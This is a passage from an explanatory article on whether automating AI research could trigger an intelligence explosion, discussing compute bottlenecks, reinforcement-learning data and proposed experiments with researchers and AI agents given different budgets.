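Better data could also avoid the limit. Ho thinks that building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning might be enough to cause an explosion, though gains from data could depend on scale too.

Existing records can't settle this, because budgets, staff and methods all grew together. Ho and Whitfill have called for experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve training. That would be expensive for a laboratory. As cheaper alternatives, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving AI agents different budgets, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Whitfill and Ho also warn that if AI labour grew but the compute for experiments did not, r could effectively fall by about two-thirds, to below 1 on their estimates.
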